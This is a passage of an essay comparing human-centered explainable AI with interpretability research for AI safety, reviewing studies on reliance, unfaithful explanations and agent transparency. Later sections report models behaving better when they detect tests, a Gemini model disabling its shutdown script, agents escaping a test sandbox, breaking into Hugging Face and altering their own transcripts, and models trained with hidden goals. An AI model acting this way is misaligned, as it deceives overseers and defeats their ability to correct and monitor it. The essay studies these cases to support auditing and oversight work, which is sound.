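Interpretability researchers have since built tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, which weakens the second part of the argument. Ehsan and Riedl partly allowed for such tools when they wrote that raw activations mean nothing to most people without a visualization or a summary in words. A tool that could reliably report that the model did not recognize the paper and was generating a likely list of authors would have given Nadeem the warning he needed.

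The first part still holds for models that companies keep on their own servers, because the company would have to run the tool and show Nadeem the result. He also could not check whether the translation was faithful. The argument therefore fairly describes what most users can get from a model's internals today, but it does not show that those internals could never help them.

### Explanations, sources and expressions of doubt

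In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of explanations that chatbots already give. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT, then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 others. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, but the researchers did not claim that they described how the model had reached it.

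| What came with Theta's answer | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's mistakes seemed plausible.

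As with the medical students in Wuhan, the net effect of explanations depends on how often the AI is right. With Theta, which was right 50% of the time, people got 52.6% of questions right with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. The two displays would produce equal results if the model were right about 57% of the time.

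Only 119 of the 308 people clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got 37% of the questions right and accepted the wrong answer on the other 63%. People who had sources but did not click got 24% right, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly.

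People followed wrong answers somewhat less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when it did not). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

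An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers tested whether people answer more accurately when an AI expresses doubt. 404 people answered eight medical yes-or-no questions and could search the internet. Some also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. People without the AI got 74% right, and people who saw its answers with no expressions of doubt got 64%, largely because few of them did their own search. A group that saw half the AI's answers begin with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" got 73% right. A group that saw impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" got 68%, which was not reliably better than the group that saw no expressions of doubt.

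The AI expressed doubt as often about right answers as about wrong ones, so people could not use the phrases to tell which answers to question. The phrases seem to have worked by making people more careful, since people who saw "I'm not sure" searched the internet more often. A model that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should help more. But the first-person phrases also made people less inclined to use the system, which gives companies a reason to leave them out.

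In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), the layout of an AI's sources had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or how transparent they found it. In the study, 372 people wrote a short essay on a policy question with an AI that cited web pages. The sources appeared in a list that users had to open, in cards that popped up when they pointed at a citation, in a list below each answer, or in a sidebar next to the text.

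How the sources were displayed did seem to affect the essays. When the AI cited few sources, people with the sidebar scored lower on critical thinking than people who had to open a list. The sidebar group did better as the number of citations grew, and by the reported estimates it overtook the list group at very roughly 20 citations. The AI showed about 26 on average. However, the essays averaged only about 125 words and were graded by a language model. The researchers also did not control how many citations each person saw, so people who asked better questions may have both received more sources and written better essays.

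Trust can also change without a matching change in behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answers to questions about research papers. In a study of 26 people, the interface lowered their trust in the model but did not detectably change how much they relied on its answers. The time limit may have kept some of them from acting on their doubts, but a study this small could also have missed a modest change.

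### Why a model's stated reasons may be false

In a study by Kim and colleagues, many of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Three who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. One said that ChatGPT's developers had trained it to produce answers "that look like an explanation".

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model generates more text from the conversation so far, and that text may not describe what produced the answer. Liao and Vaughan reprint an example from an early version of GPT-4. It translated "the doctor is here" into Portuguese with a masculine noun and explained that the masculine was the usual default. Asked for exceptions, it listed "teacher" as a profession that defaults to the feminine. In a new session, it translated "teacher" with a masculine noun and gave the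 same explanation as it had for "doctor". Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but they can't both describe a rule the model was following.

Having models write out their reasoning before they answer may not solve this problem. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 such models on 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or an apparently leaked answer key. Models chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested in 10,506 cases. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer in each case for words that referred to the hint.

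| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

In about two-thirds of the cases, a user who read only the final answer would have seen no mention of the hint. One model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 95% of its cases, and another did so in 20%. Models usually told the user about a professor's opinion but tended not to mention leaked answers to them.

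These percentages are rough. The search counted common words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint, and it missed paraphrases. Young also included every wrong answer that matched the hint, although a model might have chosen some of those answers without it. In those cases, not mentioning the hint would not be misleading.

Mentioning a hint in the reasoning also does not prove that the hint decided the answer. Young cites researchers who examined models' internal activity and found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing out reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes more encouraging work in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. Written reasoning is probably better evidence of what caused an answer than the answer itself, but it is not a complete record.

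Seeing an AI's reasoning may make people defer to it more, even when they know it lacks relevant information. In the experiment reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a relevant fact that they knew the AI lacked. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version, and 81.7% when they saw a long version.

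### What people need to know about an agent

An unfaithful explanation can do more damage when the AI acts on the user's behalf. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), a paper from the CHI workshop, argues that people who use agents need less routine conversation but more explanation. It proposes that agents explain their actions, their uncertainty and how they coordinate the work, and that users choose which explanations they see and when.

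In another paper from that workshop, Beretta and Rinzivillo point out that explanations have a drawback whenever they are given. An explanation before the agent starts can help with planning but may overload the user. One given during the work lets the user step in but interrupts whatever else the user is doing. One given afterwards helps establish who was responsible but can't prevent harm.

Studies of users suggest that people most need to know how an agent will do a task and whether it will ask them for more information. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants asked agents to make slides, and some agents wrote code to do it. "I wasn't expecting it to make the slides all in HTML!" said one participant. People who don't know a tool can't judge whether the agent is using it properly. Another participant was waiting for the agent to ask for more information, but it just went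 ahead.

The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether an agent had permission to act, whether its action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched the agent depended on the risk, their trust in it, and how tired or busy they were.

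Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to turn three spreadsheets into slides and email them to 40 clients, and the task takes 30 steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is 26%. The manager will probably soon approve without reading if the agent asks for approval at every step, but if it never asks, a mistake may reach all 40 clients.

| When | What the manager needs to know | What the agent could show |
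|---|---|---|
| Before | The plan and the tools | It will build the slides as a web page, which the manager can't edit in the usual program |
| Before | The risk and the cost | It will read only the sales folder and spend about $4 |
| During | A change of plan | The March figures are missing, so should it leave a gap or estimate them? |
| During | The last chance to stop | The finished slides and the 40 addresses, with a warning that it can't recall the emails |
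| After | What happened | Every figure linked to its source, and a list of the files changed and the money spent |
| After | What the manager can undo | It can restore the folder but can only send clients a correction |

After the manager approves the plan, the agent needs to stop only twice. The list of steps stays available, but the manager doesn't have to read it. This matches the principles that *From Review to Reuse* (2026) draws from earlier research: give an overview, let people trace individual steps, and involve them selectively.

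The software that runs the agent can record much of this information itself, including the files the agent opened, the emails it sent and the money it spent. The manager then doesn't have to trust the model's account of these facts. But if the agent writes that it left out a client because the account looked inactive, the manager can use the record to confirm the omission but not the reason. A good display would keep the recorded actions visibly separate from the model's stated reasons.

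Developers need more detail than the manager does. Participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) thought that end users might want only the names of an agent's actions, but as people building prototypes, they wanted more detail about how the agent would approach a task. They found its reasoning most useful after it had finished. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a developer of multi-agent systems likewise said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it is too late to record what happened, so the software has to keep a record from the start.

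*XAgen* describes a tool for such developers that displays an agent system's log as a diagram, collects feedback from experts and uses a language model to look for errors. Its designers interviewed 12 practitioners and then tried the tool with eight people, who found that it made failures easier to locate. The automatic search could save developers a lot of reading, but they would still need to check its results, because a language model can also be wrong about how another model failed.

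Some users prefer not to read what their agents write. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines AI companions that act on their own and keep diaries or write letters. One user set up a separate email channel partly to avoid reading her companion's letters, because she wanted to respect its privacy. Another rarely interfered with her companion's diaries, but stepped in as soon as the companion revealed her occupation on a public forum. The paper recommends showing users what the agent records about them and any action that affects the outside world, such as a public post or a purchase, without expecting them to read everything else. This is a sensible minimum for other agents too, because those actions are the most likely to harm somebody.

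These studies show what people want to know about agents, but they mostly do not establish whether this information helps people prevent mistakes. Researchers could test the sales manager's screen by planting a wrong figure or address in some runs and counting how many managers notice before the emails go out.

### Explanation as a conversation

A chatbot or agent can also let people ask about an explanation they don't understand. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that even human-centered researchers still mostly treat an explanation as a finished object, such as a chart or a summary. They want researchers to study the whole exchange, including its timing and tone, what came before it, and how the system recovers from a misunderstanding.

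They present three scenarios instead of an experiment. In the first, a health app tells Margaret, who is 72, to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks why, the app lists her blood pressure readings and a "medication adherence score". She doesn't understand the list and never mentions it to her doctor. In the second, a student called Kimi gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same explanation each time. A human tutor would probably have asked what she was thinking and discovered that she was misreading which term to isolate.

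The scenarios make a good case for explaining through conversation. Miller's survey found that people fit explanations to what the listener already believes, and a system can't do that for Kimi unless it finds out what she believes. If it gives her only a single explanation, it has to guess at her beliefs, however accurate the explanation is.

In the third scenario, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned a child and a love of the outdoors. He is satisfied, but the danger is that the assistant may have chosen the destination for other reasons and then searched the conversation for details that fit. The reply persuades him because it is tailored to him, as were the explanations that Yang and colleagues matched to people's own criteria.

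A fluent explanation may also discourage people from asking the follow-up questions that could reveal a mistake. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it added an explanation.

Mathur and Desai recognize that fluency may lead to unwarranted trust. But they also suggest that qualities such as likeability, empathy and responsiveness may shape how people receive explanations, and ask how researchers should evaluate them. If a company measured success by those qualities, a warm and attentive defense of a bad recommendation would score well. A safer test would compare how often people accept an assistant's correct and incorrect advice when they can question it and when they can't.

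A developer could check David's explanation more directly by running the same conversation several times with the child left out. If the assistant recommended the same destination just as often, the child probably had little effect on the choice.

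## How the agenda differs from interpretability research for AI safety

A developer who reran David's conversation without the mention of the child would learn whether it affected the recommendation, but not what the model did with that information. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find the internal computations that produce a neural network's behavior. Many researchers in this field work on AI safety and particularly want to know whether a model is concealing harmful aims. Human-centered XAI research instead examines whether a given person can act well with a system.

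| | Human-centered XAI | Interpretability research for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Doctors, loan officers, people subject to a decision | Researchers at AI companies, outside auditors |
| Question | Can this person act well with the system? | What does the model compute, and does it hide bad aims? |
| Object of study | The person, the workplace and what the system shows | The numbers inside the model |
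| Method | Interviews, mock-ups, experiments, field studies | Find features, trace how they combine, change them |
| Test of success | People follow right advice and reject wrong advice | Researchers can predict or change the model's behavior, or find an aim that somebody planted |

The table describes typical work. Some researchers study a network's internals out of curiosity, and safety researchers also use methods that don't involve looking inside a model.

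### How researchers look inside a model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them many times before producing the next word. Researchers first look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognizable, such as a language or a rhyme.

Interpretability researchers then trace how the parts of the network combine. If a model is given the sequence ABABA and predicts B, one component may locate an earlier A while another retrieves what came after it. Finally, the researchers change a feature and check whether the model's behavior changes as they predicted. Without this step, they might mistake a feature that only accompanies the behavior for one that causes it.

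In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They used two modified copies of the model to find out what it was representing at the end of that line. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recreate the activation closely.

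The description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

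This is much better evidence than the plausibility of the description. Editing the Frogger agent's reasons could not have changed its next move. But the descriptions are incomplete. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means recreating every activation perfectly, the tool scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The training also does not directly reward descriptions for being true. In the rabbit example, the description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text.

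### The case for looking inside

HCI experiments support part of the safety researchers' case. People trusted a meal recommender about as much when its explanation gave no information as when it gave a real one, so users' satisfaction with an explanation is not evidence that it is true. Safety researchers add that a model's good behavior in a test may not be evidence of good behavior elsewhere, because the model may detect that it is being tested.

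*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this at Anthropic. In safety tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%. The model had become better at detecting tests, and it took the most ethical action when it detected one. When researchers subtracted the internal pattern linked to this detection, the rate rose to about 8%.

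If a model recognized that it was being tested in a user study, it could give sound advice and honest explanations throughout, and even a careful measure of appropriate reliance would give good results. A user study could also miss rare behavior without any deception by the model. For example, if a model does something harmful in one answer out of 10,000, and 300 people see eight answers each, there is a 79% chance that none of them sees it.

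Researchers could instead read the reasoning a model writes out, but this may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model may also tamper with the record. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their confinement and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post that quotes the official reports, that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

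Access to a model's internals could also help prevent misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers can currently find ways around a model's safeguards only by trying them, and that looking inside the model might let them block all such methods systematically.

The evidence from inside a model is still indirect. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases in one coding evaluation, although Claude never wrote that it did. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. Nobody can directly observe whether the model had the suspicion, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by rewriting the test scenarios to be more realistic. It fell, as expected.

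### Auditors are users too

Researchers in human-centered XAI argue that even a true explanation changes no decision if nobody can use it. Ehsan and Riedl made this point about ordinary chatbot users, but it applies equally to people who inspect models professionally.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that the quality of a tool can matter little. According to Henry, OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running at the time. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

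Henry concludes that nobody read the model's internals, partly because the tools for doing so are still at an early stage. But even a perfect tool would not have helped investigators who had no access to the model. Who had access and who had switched on the monitor are organizational facts, the kind Ehsan and Riedl accused XAI researchers of leaving out.

Auditors can also misread what a tool shows them, as data scientists did with SHAP charts, which are simpler than most pictures of a network's internals. Anthropic acknowledges that trained researchers had to interpret the output of its earlier tools carefully. Written descriptions don't require this, but their fluency makes them easy to believe. In a test where Claude could have blackmailed an engineer, one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." An auditor who reads this will find it hard not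 to imagine a character who is suspicious of the test.

Anthropic's researchers have learned to read the descriptions for recurring themes and to look for support from other methods before fully trusting them. They have also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighboring words. An outside auditor would need to know this before starting, just as Google's pathologists needed to know where their AI tended to fail.

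### How the communities parted

The two programs took their names in the same year, partly in reaction to the same methods. In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl objected that XAI left out the person receiving the explanation. That year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began to use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in public. Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that he wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly suspected of misrepresenting the models they described. Ehsan and Riedl thus faulted the usual explanations for not helping people, while Olah wanted a more reliable account of the network.

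Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a different split, between mechanistic interpretability and an older community in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. NLP researchers had been examining the internals of language models since about 2016 and had held their own workshop since 2018. Olah's group studied image models at first. When it turned to language models in 2021, others were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

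Until mid-2023, researchers in the new safety-focused interpretability community mostly shared their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and those who did complained that it was reinventing their tools. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the community's reply that detailed mechanistic explanations offered deeper insight into how models behave.

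Many newcomers to interpretability research came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that language models could threaten human existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, gave millions in research grants. A training program for AI safety researchers became an important route into the field. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writes that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

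Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic". Strictly, it describes research that identifies causes inside a network. More loosely, it covers any study of a network's internals, any work by members of the new mechanistic interpretability community, or all interpretability research. A popular 2022 guide by Nanda classified one technique as mechanistic but did not classify the paper it credited with the technique that way. Many NLP researchers have since adopted the label because it attracts students and funders.

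This account does not cover HCI, where the separation is older. Abdul and colleagues found it in 2018, two years before Olah's term appeared. The communities then grew in different institutions, which affected what they studied. Human-centered researchers worked near designers and users, in universities and in company research groups such as IBM's, and met at CHI. Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic, where they could study the internals of models that outsiders could reach only through an API.

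Saphra and Wiegreffe report that at a leading machine-learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. This helps explain why people in machine learning could overlook work on language, but it doesn't measure how often they read HCI.

Some researchers have worked in both fields. In 2019 Been Kim and Martin Wattenberg wrote a paper with Carrie Cai, who led *Hello AI*, on tools to help doctors cope with imperfect algorithms. Wattenberg later contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose authors come from AI companies, safety nonprofits and universities. Kim now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

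### Finding an aim that somebody planted

Auditing exercises are the closest thing in safety research to a user study. Nanda and colleagues describe one by Marks and colleagues from 2025, in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. The exercise tests whether a set of tools lets people reach a correct conclusion and does not measure their satisfaction. An HCI researcher would recognize the design, because the researchers who trained the model know the goal and can check whether the others found it.

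Anthropic reused the exercise to test its written descriptions. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips, came from one hidden motivation. An auditor found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Auditors had previously succeeded by tracing the odd behavior to the training data, but this one had no access to the data used to implant the motivation.

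The auditor was an AI agent, so the result shows that the tool helps a machine. A company could run such an agent many times. If each attempt independently succeeds 13% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 75%. Somebody would then have to read ten reports, most of them wrong, and decide which to believe. The exercise did not test how well people do that.

It also did not test for false accusations, because the target always had a hidden aim. Suppose a company audits 200 models, ten of which have a hidden aim. If its auditors find six of the ten and wrongly accuse one in ten of the others, only six of their 25 accusations are right. An auditor who trusts the tool too much makes the same error as a doctor who accepts wrong advice, and researchers could measure it in the same way by including models with no hidden aim.

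Some researchers now design explanations mainly for machines to read. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) develops statistical models that AI agents can interpret easily, and uses language models to rate the interpretability of these statistical models. It leaves open whether people would agree with those ratings. If agents do most of the auditing, the person who needs an explanation may be the manager who has to act on an agent's report.

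### A model that teaches its user

Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, deliberately bring the two programs closer. They contrast "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals, with "agentic" ones, in which the model helps a person understand it through conversation. The model has to take the initiative, converse over several turns, and work out what the person knows and misunderstands, while the person comes to understand the model better.

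In one of their examples, a person wants to know how a model rates answers and learns from it that flowery language scores well. The researchers would then ask the person to guess the model's ratings of new answers, and compare the guesses with the actual ratings. In another example, a chess program infers that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positions, and sets puzzles that lead toward a strategy no human has used.

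This is close to the conversation that Mathur and Desai wanted for their struggling algebra student. The paper cites HCI work, including the survey by Abdul and colleagues. The model could write a summary at the end of the conversation, like the minutes of a meeting, which would answer an auditor who objected that a conversation leaves nothing for others to inspect.

Been Kim and colleagues admit that the method depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could leave out whatever matters most, so they recommend inspective methods for finding deception. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with the researchers' changes.

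Even an honest model may explain its own behavior incorrectly, because models often lack access to its causes. A model that tracks its user's beliefs can also choose the explanation that user will find most convincing, much as Yang and colleagues matched explanations to people's own criteria. Testing whether people can predict the model's behavior would catch some of these problems, since a persuasive but false explanation should make their predictions worse.

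Such tests are expensive, and every conversation goes differently, so Been Kim and colleagues propose using language models in place of people during development. This could save time when comparing early versions, but a model might not reproduce the fear of blame that Ehsan's firewall analysts had. Their final goal is still to teach real people.

### From full explanation to useful tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that this was no longer their main goal and that they would work directly on problems that matter for safety. They now judge a method by whether it helps with a specific task that stands in for the real problem.

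The team changed its mind partly because of a year spent largely on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. The team had judged the method by how accurately the features could recreate the activations. That accuracy improved, but the team could not say how a given amount of error would affect anyone using the features. The method also often disappointed on practical tasks. For example, it did not beat a simpler technique at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. It was good, however, at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

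HCI researchers had similarly complained that XAI developers measured properties of explanations instead of what people could do with them. Nanda and colleagues reached their view from experience with their own methods, and they apply it to tasks done by researchers rather than doctors.

For example, in their work on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model had been told that it would be shut down before it finished a set of math problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it complied every time. They did not need to examine the model's internals. They had asked a contrastive question of the kind Miller describes, whether the model was resisting shutdown or was confused, and the answer determined what to do next.

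Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. For years it mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey says that over the past year it has turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies that describe models' thinking at other levels of detail. Anthropic now uses tools that turn internal activity into text as the basis for monitors on its products, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

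Researchers have already used these tools to answer some practical questions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

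Another reason Lindsey gives for the change is that, after several incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets, Anthropic needs to investigate the causes and explain them to the public in terms people can follow. A diagram that satisfies a specialist will not be enough. Researchers will have to decide what a regulator or a worried customer needs to know, and check whether they have understood it.

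### Disagreements about evidence and about goals

Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, thinks it may be much closer than people supposed. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and estimates from preliminary checks that about 90% of the units in one large language model have a single main function. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. He calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one function. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks about buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

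Other researchers could settle much of this by repeating the checks on more models. They could also settle whether written descriptions help human auditors by giving the descriptions to a random half of a group of auditors and counting each half's correct findings and false accusations.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers judge practical interpretability work by safety tasks, they will keep methods that improve the score and neglect those that produce understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but disagree among themselves about how many. Results will eventually show which approach produced better tools, but that won't fully settle the dispute, because some people want to understand neural networks even if doing so produces no tools.

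The difference between human-centered XAI and safety research affects what each side accepts as a good test. Been Kim and colleagues would test whether people can predict a model's behavior, which HCI researchers had criticized as a substitute task. Both can be right, because a researcher may need to predict what a model will do, while a doctor needs to know whether it is correct about the patient.

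The two fields also address different harms. The bank's model that refused Ahmed a loan had no hidden aims, and a complete description of its computations would not have shown that its rule was out of date. Conversely, a coding assistant might give its users clear and useful explanations while concealing that it behaves differently when it predicts that nobody is checking. A company could have both problems at once, and its spending on each depends on whom it most wants to protect.
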